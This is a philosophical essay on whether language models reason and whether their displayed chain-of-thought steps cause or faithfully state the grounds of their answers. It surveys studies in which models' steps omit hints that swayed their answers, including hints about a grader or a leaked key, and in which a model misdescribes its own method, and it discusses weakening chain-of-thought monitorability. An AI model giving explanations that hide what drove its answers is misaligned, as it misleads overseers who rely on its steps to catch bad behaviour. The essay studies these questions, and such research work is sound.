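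### Inference as a refined kind of association

Buckner regards inference as a refined form of association, and denies the sharp divide between them that the argument has assumed so far. The lioness in his example can class a new giraffe with the ones she has met before without using a logical rule or separately thinking that her evidence supports her conclusion.

If Buckner is right, models might infer by associating. Gottlieb and colleagues allow that the boundary between inference and association may not be sharp, but say this doesn't matter as long as every direct way of changing a model is a form of conditioning. On Buckner's view it does matter, because the lioness learned to infer through repeated association, so evidence that models learn by conditioning wouldn't settle whether they infer.

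Buckner's standard still excludes some of what models do. He and Millière say that to meet it, a model would have to use general procedures that respond to the structure of what it represents. Completing "Curiosity killed the" with "cat" from memory would not qualify, but tracing a variable through a new program probably would.

Laukaityte and Colombo, in *Inference in (neuro)cognitive systems*, also place inference and association on a continuum. They define an inference as a transition between representations that can be more or less rational, given the information that matters to an organism, and they allow that some artificial systems could make inferences. The definition is harder to apply to a model than to a lioness. A lioness who misjudges the sand gets kicked, so in a clear sense she inferred badly. A chatbot has no such stake in the answer, so the goals of its training or its users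 would have to take the place of an organism's needs.

### Whether the word "reasoning" fits

In *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, Højer (2025) argues that the usual definitions of reasoning don't fit what transformers do. Transformers are the type of neural network behind today's language models. He finds that most definitions amount to thinking about something logically and systematically, whereas he describes a transformer by κ(y | x), the probability that token y comes next after text x. Because the text has a maximum length, the process is a Markov chain, meaning that the probabilities of what comes next depend only on the current state, which here is the text the model can take into account.

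Højer uses this description to define two measures of how closely a model follows logic. Rewording a text without changing its logic should barely change the probabilities, and ε is the largest change allowed. When the text contains the premises of a rule such as modus ponens, the conclusion should have a probability of at least 1 − δ. Thus if the model gives "wet" a probability of 0.97 after the rain premises, δ must be at least 0.03. Training rewards the model for matching its data but doesn't force ε or δ to be small. Højer concludes that any logic in a model's output reflects regularities in the data. He prefers to say that models perform "inference" in the statistician's sense of generalizing or predicting from a sample.

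A step-by-step format is weak evidence of reasoning. But a definition of reasoning that requires logical thinking also excludes a gambler who expects tails after five heads, even though philosophers have good reason to say he is reasoning, only badly. People, like models, are not guaranteed to be logically consistent. Models can produce enormous numbers of valid steps in computer-checked proofs, although there a checker enforces the logic.

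The Markov description gives the probability of each output but little information about what happens inside a model. The same kind of description could apply to a person with a limited memory who answers questions by text message. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible texts of 1,000 tokens, so no network could store a separate set of probabilities for each. It has to compute them, and the computation might follow logical rules or rely on shallow resemblances. Højer acknowledges that the structure of this computation is hidden inside the network. His measures are still useful because a model with a general rule should score well on both familiar and unfamiliar subjects.

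### From answering questions to having beliefs

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever's defense of AI minds starts instead with what models plainly seem to do. As Millière and Buckner explain the argument, people easily and reliably identify acts such as answering a question, and they should trust this practice when a machine answers. Answering a question makes sense only as the act of something with beliefs and intentions, so anyone justified in saying that a model answered a question is also justified in crediting it with those states, without examining its internal workings.

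A critic can accept that models answer questions in some sense but deny that answering in that sense requires beliefs, since a pocket calculator also answers questions about multiplication. Models do much more than calculators, and the more varied and coherent their behaviour is, the more natural it becomes to explain it by beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein are more cautious because they think beliefs and desires require stable dispositions to act as well as internal representations, and they regard the evidence about models as inconclusive.

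Even if Cappelen and Dever are right that models have beliefs, their argument doesn't show that any particular belief is based on another. The loyal friend can answer questions about the accused woman's innocence and the alibi without basing one belief on the other.

### What each account would require

The evidence needed to show that a model infers depends on the account of inference. On a causal view, the premises must produce the conclusion by a suitable route. On a built-in-rule view, the model must also have a rule that responds to logical form. Wu and colleagues' network suggests that transformers can learn something like such a rule, although the researchers trained it specifically to trace variables. Millière and Buckner report evidence that models trained on ordinary text have a general mechanism for syllogisms, but that conflicting knowledge elsewhere in the model can override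 it. People show a similar weakness when they accept an invalid argument because its conclusion is believable.

On a taking view, asking a model whether its premises support its conclusion is not enough, because it might answer well without having relied on that support. A better test would cast doubt on the support but not on the premise. For example, a model might conclude that Bob did well on an exam from the fact that he left looking happy, and then learn that he leaves every exam looking happy. If it became less confident, it would at least be sensitive to whether the premise supports the conclusion. Boghossian would still ask whether anyone could hold the model responsible.

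On a single-judgment view, a reasoner must consider the premises together. A transformer can draw on all the earlier text within its context window when it computes each token, so two premises in a conversation are not isolated from each other the way Bob's beliefs about the frittata and Duluth were. But a model could have both premises available without understanding that the conclusion must be true if they are.

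| View | What a model would need | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | Premises that bring about the conclusion by a suitable route | Whether the answer changes when researchers alter the premises or the internal states that carry them |
| Built-in rule | Sentence-like internal states and a logical rule that applies to any subject | Mechanisms that work regardless of content; Højer's measures on unfamiliar subjects |
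| Taking | Regarding the premises as supporting the conclusion, and drawing it for that reason | Whether doubt about the support alone weakens the conclusion; for Boghossian, also whether the model can be responsible |
| Single judgment | One act or state in which it grasps the premises and the conclusion as connected | Whether an internal state represents the connection, and whether the model holds the conclusion through that state |

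## Does a model's answer depend on its displayed steps?

A model can write down a subtotal and then compute the total without using it. Whether the model used the subtotal is a causal question. Such questions are easier to investigate in a model than in a person because researchers can restart a model from any point in its steps, give it different text, and read the values inside the network as it runs.

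### Tests of dependence

There are four main kinds of test:

- **Cutting the steps short.** Researchers stop the model partway and make it answer at once, for instance by adding "Therefore, the final answer is". If it gives the same answer as it does after all its steps, it did not need the rest of them.
- **Corrupting a step.** They change something in the steps, such as a number, and see whether the answer changes.
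- **Resampling.** They go back to just before a sentence and let the model continue from there many times. Because the software picks tokens partly at random, the model sometimes writes a different sentence, and researchers can compare the answers that follow.
- **Reading the answer from internal activity.** They train a small program, called a probe, to predict the final answer from the network's internal values before the steps end.

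The first three are interventions, but a probe only shows that the network's values contain information about the answer, which the network may not be using.

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut or corrupted models' displayed steps. They found that models relied heavily on the steps for some tasks and hardly at all for others, and that larger models relied on them less for most tasks. Developers had not trained those models to write long sequences of steps, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

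### An invented example

Suppose a model answers two questions a hundred times each. One is the question about rain and wet streets. The other asks for 357 × 48 + 1,264, and the model writes two steps: 357 × 48 = 17,136, and 17,136 + 1,264 = 18,400. The figures in this table are invented.

| What the model has before it answers | Correct answers about the streets, out of 100 | Correct answers to the sum, out of 100 |
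|---|---|---|
| No steps | 98 | 14 |
| The first step | 98 | 88 |
| All the steps | 99 | 96 |
| The first step, altered | 97 | 6 |

The model's answer to the easy question doesn't seem to depend on the steps. Even when researchers change "it rained" to "it was dry" in the first step, the model nearly always answers that the streets are wet, because the question itself mentions the rain. On the arithmetic problem, the model does badly without steps and worse when researchers change 17,136 to 17,236 in the steps.

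Suppose also that 85 of the 100 answers after that change are 18,500, which is what the altered step implies. This would show that the model's answer depends on the number in the step. It would be better evidence than the drop in accuracy, since any strange text might cause a model to make mistakes.

An average score can hide how much more writing steps helps on sums than on easy questions. If a test consisted of 80% easy questions and 20% sums, writing steps would raise the model's score from 81.2% to 98.4%. This 17.2-point gain is the weighted average of a 1-point gain on the easy questions and an 82-point gain on the sums.

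Deleting a single step can also mislead researchers. If they removed the first step of the sum but left the second, the model could still read 18,400 from the second. The first step would seem useless, even though the model had needed it to write the second.

### When the answer settles

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found a similar contrast in two large models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. The models answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall, and GPQA-Diamond, which tests graduate-level science. At successive points in the steps, the researchers tried to predict the final answer by using a probe, by forcing the model to answer, and by asking a second model whether the text so far had indicated an answer.

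On the recall questions, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the start, well before the second model could find an answer in the text. On the science questions, all three methods began near chance and improved as the steps went on. The researchers scored how differently the probe's accuracy and the second model's accuracy grew, with a score near 0 meaning they grew together. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.417 on the recall questions and 0.012 on the science questions. GPT-OSS scored 0.435 and 0.227, so its steps lagged behind its internal activity even on hard questions.

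Boppana and colleagues call steps "performative" when the model writes as though it were still deliberating even though its answer is already predictable. The early forced answers show that the models usually didn't need their steps to answer the recall questions. On the science questions, the steps do seem to cause the answers, but these tests don't show whether the steps do so through their content.

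A model may also need some of its steps but not the rest. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) studied only questions that a model needed its steps to answer correctly. They tested three models on problems in mathematics, logic and science, cutting the steps off after each sentence. In 3,119 sequences of steps from one of the models, gpt-oss-20b, confidence typically jumped at a single sentence. In the median sequence, the largest jump was 4.6 times the second largest.

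The researchers call this point the commitment boundary. A model from Google's Gemma family often reached it after only 13–23% of its tokens, and gpt-oss-20b after 43–68%. Before the boundary, gpt-oss-20b sometimes favoured other answers, and these tended to recur when it tried a problem again. Afterwards, it often wrote as if it were rechecking its work, but the answer it would have given stayed the same.

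Scalena and colleagues then corrupted numbers in gpt-oss-20b's steps on competition mathematics by adding or subtracting up to 5. When they kept only the text up to the boundary and changed a fifth of its numbers, the model gave its original answer in 61% of runs. When they kept all the text and changed a fifth of the numbers after the boundary, it did so in 95%. Changing half the numbers instead lowered these rates to 27% and 72%.

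The paper concludes that the later steps are "epiphenomenal", meaning they have little or no effect. This claim is too strong, because corrupting half the later numbers changed the answer in 28% of runs. The model was evidently still sensitive to this text, though the original version gave it no reason to change its answer. Corrupting the later steps was also less likely to change the answer because the model could still use the uncorrupted earlier text.

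In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on seven sets of problems. They used the logit lens, which converts a network's intermediate values into probabilities for the next token. At each step, they checked whether the correct answer had a probability above 0.3 and whether the text had already stated it. The two checks agreed at 61.9% of steps on average. In 58.0% of the mismatches they classified, the internal signal was barely changing while the model kept writing.

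Replacing the text of such steps changed accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, which is good evidence that those steps did not cause the answers. The 61.9% figure is harder to interpret because it depends on the probability of the correct answer, so a model that had settled early on a wrong answer would look undecided. Agreement also varied with the task, from 91.4% for one model on a set of logic problems to 4.4% for another on a set of planning problems.

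Surprisingly, Li and colleagues found that the signs tended to agree less where writing steps helped more. This is compatible with the finding that steps are more useful on harder questions, because a model can need its first ten lines to reach an answer and then write thirty more that don't change it.

### Which sentences change the outcome

Cutting the steps short and forcing an answer can miss the importance of a plan. A model that has just written "I'll multiply first" doesn't yet have the product, so it may answer wrongly if forced to answer at once, even though the plan helps it reach the right answer. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem in *Thought Anchors* by resampling. They used a model with 14 billion parameters and ten difficult mathematics problems, each of which it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For each problem they took one correct and one incorrect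 attempt, and at each sentence they let the model continue 100 times.

They compared the answers that followed the original sentence with those that followed a sentence of different meaning. If Q(a) is the share of continuations that reach answer a after the original sentence, and P(a) is the share after the alternatives, the sentence's importance is:

> Σ P(a) × ln(P(a) / Q(a))

The sum runs over all the answers, and it is zero when the two distributions are the same. For example, suppose 80% of continuations are right after the original sentence and 40% after the alternatives, and all the wrong continuations give the same answer. The importance is then 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.8) + 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.2), or about 0.38.

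On the resampling measure, the most important sentences tended to be plans and expressions of doubt, including decisions to go back and try again. Calculations ranked lower, although they had ranked highest when the researchers forced the model to answer after each sentence. A calculation can be necessary for the answer but follow almost inevitably from an earlier plan, in which case resampling attributes the calculation's importance to the plan.

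One problem asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, so the model was at first working towards an answer of 20. But the leading 6 is 110 in binary, which has only three digits, so the correct answer is 19. At its thirteenth sentence, the model turned to converting the number to decimal. The chance of a correct answer, which had been falling for several sentences, then rose sharply. Making the model answer immediately after that sentence would not have revealed the rise, because it had not yet done the conversion.

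The researchers also blocked a chosen sentence from influencing later parts of the text. In the same problem, this linked the decision to recheck the answer of 20 to a sentence about thirty sentences later that noted the conflict with 19. The results of blocking and resampling were positively correlated in 19 of the 20 attempts, though the average correlation was only 0.20.

Bogdan and colleagues compared sentences with different meanings, so their results suggest that steps affect answers through their content. But sentences that differ in meaning also differ in wording, and the main results come from one model and ten problems. The evidence would be stronger if changing a plan altered the outcome and merely rewording the plan did not.

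### Doing more without writing

Whether a question is easy depends on the model. For recall questions, Boppana and colleagues could read the answer earlier in larger models of the DeepSeek-R1 family than in smaller ones. If a later version of the invented model could do the sum without intermediate steps, cutting its steps short would no longer show that it needed them.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that the ability to reason without written steps improves with pretraining. Models with lower perplexity after pretraining, the usual measure of its success, were better at it. Perplexity is lower when a model predicts text better. A perplexity of 8 means that the model's predictions are as uncertain, on average, as a choice among eight equally likely tokens. Some changes to the network's design also improved this ability.

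draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence for the link with perplexity. The post also points to a report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, which passes its values through the same layers repeatedly. A network of this kind can do more computation before it writes the next token.

OpenAI concludes that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their steps. But the finding about perplexity concerns what models can do without steps, so it doesn't show whether any particular displayed step helps cause the answer. Someone who can add three numbers in her head may still rely on a subtotal she writes down.

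### Does the content of the steps matter?

Writing steps gives a model more text to use and lets it do more computation before it answers. Lanham and colleagues tried to separate these effects by replacing the steps with dots, which did not improve the model's answers.

*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), by Jacob Pfau and colleagues, showed that a network can learn to benefit from meaningless dots placed before its answer. The researchers trained transformers on artificial problems, such as finding three items in a list that add up to zero. With the dots, the networks solved problems they could not solve when they had to answer immediately. A network can do a different part of the search at each dot and combine the results at the end. The dots helped cause the answer even though they have no content. But the networks needed special training to learn this, so the result doesn't show that ordinary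 displayed steps work the same way.

In *Beyond Semantics* (2025), Kaya Stechly and colleagues trained small transformers to find paths through mazes, using records of a standard search method as the steps. They trained other networks on records from different mazes, so the steps still looked meaningful but were irrelevant. These networks solved mazes about as well as the first group, and sometimes did better on unfamiliar kinds of maze. So a network can find a path even if its steps are not a correct record of a search. But training on mismatched steps is likely to teach a network to ignore what they mean, whereas training on relevant steps might teach it to use them.

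In their position paper *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues argue that calling a model's intermediate tokens "reasoning" or "thinking" misleads people about how models work and encourages misplaced trust. They are right that steps can look like reasoning without playing the role that reasoning would. That is a good reason to test whether a particular model uses its steps, but it doesn't show that no model does.

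Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, considers whether steps help because of the content of the text, the extra computation, or the path that the network's hidden states take. Wang favours hidden states as the default explanation. Probes can sometimes find an answer in them before it appears in the text, and researchers have improved models' reasoning by changing hidden states directly, without asking for steps. He allows that text may matter more in some tasks, especially when the system is built so that its answer has to come from the written steps.

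A model's answer can depend on both its written text and its hidden states. When a model uses a written subtotal, the subtotal affects the answer by changing the network's hidden states. The hidden states can therefore carry out the computation even when they need the content of the text to do so. Evidence that a network sometimes settles on an answer before writing it down suggests that the text written after that point is less important, but it doesn't cast doubt on the importance of text the network has already used.

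Wang describes a fair test of whether a step's content affects the answer, in which researchers keep the amount of computation fixed and change only what the step means. If the content matters, the answer should change systematically, text of the same length without the relevant content should help less, and the answer should not already be settled in the hidden states.

The corrupted numbers in the commitment study come closest to the first part of this test. Changing a number by a few units barely affects the text's length or layout. Yet when Scalena and colleagues changed half the numbers before the boundary, the model kept its original answer in only 27% of runs. This is the best evidence here that steps can cause an answer through their content. But they counted any different answer as a change, without checking whether it followed from the altered numbers, as 18,500 does in the invented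 example. Some of the effect may therefore be confusion.

Another kind of evidence comes from giving one model's steps to another. *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (2026) measures how likely a model is to succeed when it continues from a partial sequence of steps. Models could benefit from partial sequences written by stronger models. The second model receives only the text, not the stronger model's hidden states, so any insight it gains from the stronger model must be in the text. Longer text also gives the second model more computation, but this is less likely to explain the whole benefit, because it is difficult to teach networks to use dots for extra computation.

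Li, Damianou and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models*, looked for the effects of a flawed step inside a small model, Qwen 3-4B. The model judged whether requests for music playlists were safe, and the researchers inserted the flawed step halfway through its text. The model's internal signal of safety soon recovered in easy cases but stayed different for several steps in hard ones. This difference isn't surprising, because the researchers had defined hard cases as those in which flawed steps damaged the model's performance. The study adds evidence that a flawed step can have a lasting effect inside the network, but it doesn't show that hard questions in general produce this effect.

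### From a cause to a ground

Even a perfect test of content would not show that a step is a ground, because the depressive's thought about his own fun could pass it without being one. The classmate who copies a proof is a closer comparison to a model. If someone changed the last line on the page, the last line he writes would change in the same way. His line depends on the content of the page, but he has inferred nothing from it.

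A model could likewise answer 18,500 because it copies whatever number comes last. The result would be stronger evidence if the model were given only the altered product, 17,236, and added 1,264 itself. That would rule out copying and show that the model uses the number in a further calculation. On a causal or built-in-rule view, this could be good evidence of inference, especially if the model did the same with many other numbers, but someone who accepts the taking condition would want more evidence.

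Another test is to cast doubt only on whether a step supports the answer, as in the case of Bob's exam. Suppose the model has correctly written that 357 × 48 = 17,136, and the user then explains that the 48 was a misprint for 38. The step is still true, but it no longer supports the answer to the intended question. A model that treats the product as a ground for its answer should stop using it and work out 357 × 38 instead. Deleting or corrupting the step doesn't test for this, because both change the step itself.

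A step can be a ground for an answer even if the answer would have been the same without it. In the piano comparison, Margot helps to hold up the piano even though Johanna could manage alone. Similarly, a model might use its steps on an easy question that it could answer without them. Cutting the steps short shows that they were not necessary, but not what the model relied on when it had them. Resampling has the same limitation, because another sentence might lead to the same answer by a different route. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't fully deal with such cases.

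Even when a model needs its steps to reach an answer, they may not reveal why it gave that answer. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) distinguishes how necessary the steps are from what a reader can learn from them, such as which method the model used or what influenced its choice. For example, a model might need written arithmetic to work out the cost of each of two holidays, but recommend one because of something it never mentions.

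## Do the displayed steps state the grounds of the answer?

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, call steps causal if changing or removing them would change the answer. They think causal steps can still be unfaithful, because such steps can leave out other things that influenced the answer, as in the example of the two holidays.

Tests that cut or corrupt the steps can't detect an omission, since they only alter what the model has written. Li and colleagues, who studied the playlist requests, accept that a model may need its steps and still use other processes that the steps don't describe. To find an omission, researchers have to know about an influence independently of the steps, and the easiest way is to plant one themselves.

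### Hints that the steps leave out

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues showed GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 some solved multiple-choice questions in which the correct answer was always in the same position. When given a new question, the models often chose that position too, and accuracy on a set of tasks fell by as much as 36%. According to Barez and colleagues, the models' explanations never mentioned the position and instead gave reasons for whichever option the model had picked.

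Those models are now of historical interest. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, which developers had trained to write long sequences of steps. They added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude's steps mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. The steps that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so the models didn't omit it simply for lack of space.

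Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, extended the experiment to 12 models with publicly available weights. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint, then answered them again with each of six hints, all of which pointed to the same wrong option. Young counted a hint as having influenced the model if the answer changed to that option. The five hints that added text did this 10,276 times, in about a third of runs. (The sixth only moved the wrong option to first place, and it rarely had any effect.)

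Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, then judged whether the steps openly relied on the hint. It decided that they did in 69.7% of cases, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The size of the model made little difference, but the kind of hint made a large one:

| What the hint told the model | Openly relied on, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | According to a word search and three other models |
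|---|---|---|
| It had given this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question list this answer as correct | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The two methods of judging disagree most in cases involving a professor's opinion. The word search accepted any steps that said what the professor believes, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 had to decide whether the argument depended on that belief. A model might write that a professor favours option C, add that it will check for itself, and then argue for C. If the professor's opinion determined its answer, the steps mention the real ground but wrongly present the model's own argument as the reason for choosing C.

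DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in this experiment, far above the 39% that Chen and colleagues found. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed, and that the standard for mentioning a hint was broader. So the higher figures for newer models are weak evidence that their steps leave out less.

Some steps that don't mention the hint may be accurate, because the hint may not have caused the switch. Young ran each question only once without a hint, and a model unsure of its answer might have switched to the hinted option anyway. The hint that only moved an option gives a rough idea of how often this happens, since it produced 186 switches, compared with 650 for the hint about an earlier conversation. If 186 of those 650 switches were accidents that the steps rightly didn't attribute to the hint, excluding them would raise the rate at which steps credit the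 hint from 35.5% to about 50%, and about half of the real cases would still leave it out.

Young also searched for words related to the hint and found them in the steps in about 87.5% of cases, but in the final answer in only about 28.6%. Young takes this as a sign that models suppress the acknowledgement. A more mundane explanation is that final answers are short and mostly report a result. Either way, a user who sees only the final answer is much less likely to learn about the hint.

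### A method the model did not use

Steps can also describe a process that never took place. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 using two parallel routes. One estimated the sum from numbers near 36 and 60, while the other worked out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together these gave 95. But when asked how it got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens.

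Barez and colleagues include this among their examples of unfaithful steps. It differs slightly from the others because the model gave its explanation after it had answered. If it had written out the carrying first, it might have used those digits to produce the 95. It also isn't obvious that the explanation got the grounds wrong. The answer rested on the two numbers in the question, which the model named correctly, and a person who adds 7 and 5 at a glance can't describe how her brain does it either. The model's mistake was to report a procedure it hadn't used. This is understandable, because it was trained on human writing, which contains many explanations of carrying and few, if any, of what happens inside Claude.

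### Two definitions of faithfulness

Barez and colleagues call steps faithful only if they meet three conditions:

- They are sound, meaning that they follow the standards of correct reasoning.
- They are causally relevant. If someone could replace a statement with its opposite and still get the same answer, the statement fails this condition.
- They are complete, in that they disclose everything causally relevant to the conclusion. This doesn't require a separate line for every internal computation.

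Soundness doesn't seem necessary here. A gambler who writes "five heads in a row, so tails is due" has stated exactly what his conclusion rests on, even though it's a bad ground. Barez and colleagues have a stronger example, in which a model writes that the hypotenuse of a triangle is 16 and later uses the correct value, 13, without comment. But those steps are misleading because the answer didn't rest on the 16, and the second condition already covers that.

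The hint experiments test completeness. Barez and colleagues doubt that current models can achieve it, since a transformer may reach an answer by many routes at once while its text describes them one after another, if at all. Omissions matter in practice because developers often have another model read an AI system's displayed steps, its actions or both to catch bad behaviour. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report for the UK AI Security Institute that many of the properties this oversight depends on are weakening, some faster than expected.

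Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that steps need not be complete to be faithful. For them, steps are faithful if they match the computation that matters to the decision, and a summary can do this while leaving things out. In their tests of three small models, at least 80% of the steps written under an influential hint failed to mention it, but they dispute that this makes the steps unfaithful.

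A summary can be accurate and still mislead if it leaves out one of the grounds for the answer. Suppose a referee recommends a candidate partly because she is his niece, but his letter mentions only her publications. Everything in the letter may be true, yet it misleads anyone who wants to know why he recommends her.

Zaman and Srivastava offer three kinds of evidence that steps can be faithful without mentioning the hint. First, they ran other tests on steps that omitted the hint, such as replacing all the steps with three dots. In many settings the answer changed in more than 20% of cases, and in one setting it changed in 60%. This shows that models used some of these steps, but a model can use steps that don't state all the grounds of its answer.

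Secondly, they let the models answer each question 128 times and estimated the chance that a model would mention the hint at least once in several attempts. For Google's gemma-3-4b-it and the professor hint, the chance was close to 90% with 16 attempts. They conclude that much of the apparent unfaithfulness is incompleteness, because the model can mention the hint if given more attempts. But if the model had an independent 13% chance of mentioning the hint in each attempt, the chance of at least one mention in 16 would be about 89% (1 − 0.87¹⁶). A reader normally sees one attempt, and at that rate it would omit the hint 87% of the time.

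They reply that if mentions were due to luck, repeated attempts should help similarly with every kind of hint, but they hardly helped the small models mention hints in attached data or in black squares beside an option. That doesn't rule out luck, because the chance of a mention can differ between kinds of hint. If the chance were 0.1% per attempt, 16 attempts would produce a mention less than 2% of the time, and the extra attempts would seem to make no difference.

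### Hints that work through the steps

The third kind of evidence is much better. Suppose a hint points to option C. The researchers collect the steps a model writes without the hint and the steps it writes with the hint, discarding any of the latter that mention the hint. They then give the model the hint along with the unhinted steps, and any rise in the probability of C is the hint's direct effect. They also give it the hinted steps without the hint, and any rise in that case is an effect that passes through the steps.

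In a made-up example, C might have a probability of 0.10 with neither the hint nor the hinted steps, 0.30 with only the hint, and 0.55 with only the hinted steps. The hint's direct effect would be 0.20, and its effect through the steps would be 0.45.

With the professor hint, the effect through the steps was reliably different from zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions. The direct effect was generally larger when attached data revealed the answer, and the effect through the steps was generally larger when black squares marked the option. The results for a larger model, Qwen-3-32B, were less consistent, and with the attached data, its steps made the hinted answer less likely.

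A hint can influence an answer by influencing an argument that doesn't include the hint. For example, a hint might lead a model to write an argument for C, and the model might then answer C on the basis of that argument. The steps would state the ground correctly and omit only why the model argued for C rather than B. Similarly, in Neta's example of the hairless dog, Adede's remark helped to explain So-Hyun's belief but was not her ground for it.

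This defence fails where most of the hint's effect bypasses the steps, as it often did with the attached data. Where the effect passes through the steps, the defence is still incomplete, because the professor's opinion might also be a ground of the answer. One could test this by leaving the hint and the steps in place and adding that the professor was talking about a different question. If the model then changed its answer from C, that answer probably rested on the professor's opinion, whatever the steps contained. If it kept C, the argument in the steps may have been enough.

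### People also misstate their reasons

Barez and colleagues compare models with people, citing Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In the paper's best-known study, shoppers examined four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and said which was the best. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None gave its position as a reason, and when the experimenters asked, nearly all denied that position could have mattered. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often can't observe what causes their judgements, and instead give causes that would plausibly explain them. Claude's account of carrying the 1 fits this description well.

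In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which was more attractive. Sometimes the researchers used sleight of hand to give the person the photograph she had rejected, then asked why she had chosen it. People noticed no more than about a quarter of the switches. When they missed a switch, they explained a choice they hadn't made, sometimes by pointing to a feature, such as earrings, that only the rejected face had. The researchers called this choice blindness.

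Critics have questioned how much either experiment proves. Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected in 1978 that Nisbett and Wilson often expected people to report differences between groups, which no individual could observe. Ben Newell and David Shanks argued in 2014 that position probably didn't affect the shoppers directly. People tend to examine a row from left to right, and they may favour the latest item if it seems no worse than the others. If so, a shopper who said she liked the knit could have been right about her reason. Position would explain why that pair seemed best to her, much as a hint might explain why a model produced one argument rather than another.

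Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the choice-blindness experiment in 2013, but for some choices an interviewer first helped participants recall in detail how they had chosen. Participants detected 80% of the switches after these interviews. This suggests that many people had some access to their reasons and lost track of them, though the interviews might also have helped them remember the faces better.

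### Lacking grounds and lacking self-knowledge

Someone who wrongly reports why she believes something may have had a ground and misidentified it, like Wiley, who cites a clear view of the roadrunner when his belief rests on a blur. Or she may have had no ground, only a cause, and made up a reason when someone asked for one. The report sounds the same in both cases, but the belief should respond differently to new information. Wiley, for example, should lose confidence if he learns that a tumbleweed could have made the blur.

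Under the taking condition, a reasoner must take her premises to support her conclusion. Presumably no shopper took a pair's being on the right to support its being the best. If the condition is correct, no shopper used position as a premise, so the shoppers were right to leave it out of their reasons, though wrong to deny that it had any influence. The same goes for a hint that raises the probability of an answer without the model's taking it to support that answer. Steps that omit such a hint give an incomplete causal history, but they don't misstate the grounds of the answer.

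Siegel would judge these cases differently because she thinks the pizza eater's conclusion rests on things the eater can't identify. On that view, an unnoticed hint could be one of the answer's grounds, and steps that left it out would misstate those grounds. The hint experiments can't settle this disagreement because both sides can accept every percentage in them.

How strongly a wrong report suggests that there was no taking depends on what takings are about. On a minimal view, a person takes one fact to support another, and saying afterwards what moved her is a separate task that requires memory and self-knowledge. She can fail at it even if she reasoned well. If a taking is instead a judgement about her own beliefs, as on Neta's earlier account, frequent errors are harder to explain. Boghossian's view is in between, because he thinks a reasoner is aware, or can become aware, of why she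 draws her conclusion. He can accept that she later misremembers her premises, but not that she could never have identified them, even while reasoning from them.

Whether a model mentions a hint doesn't settle whether it took the hint to support its answer. It might treat the professor's opinion as support without writing this down. It might also write "since the professor says C" because such phrases are common after a mention of a professor, while its answer rests on something else.

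The two cases also differ in timing. The shopper explained her choice after making it, so her explanation couldn't have affected it. A model's displayed steps come before its answer, so the answer can come to depend on a justification that the model first produced because of a hint. Something similar can happen to people over a longer period. In later experiments by Johansson and colleagues, people who had accepted a switched photograph as their own choice tended to prefer that face when they chose again.
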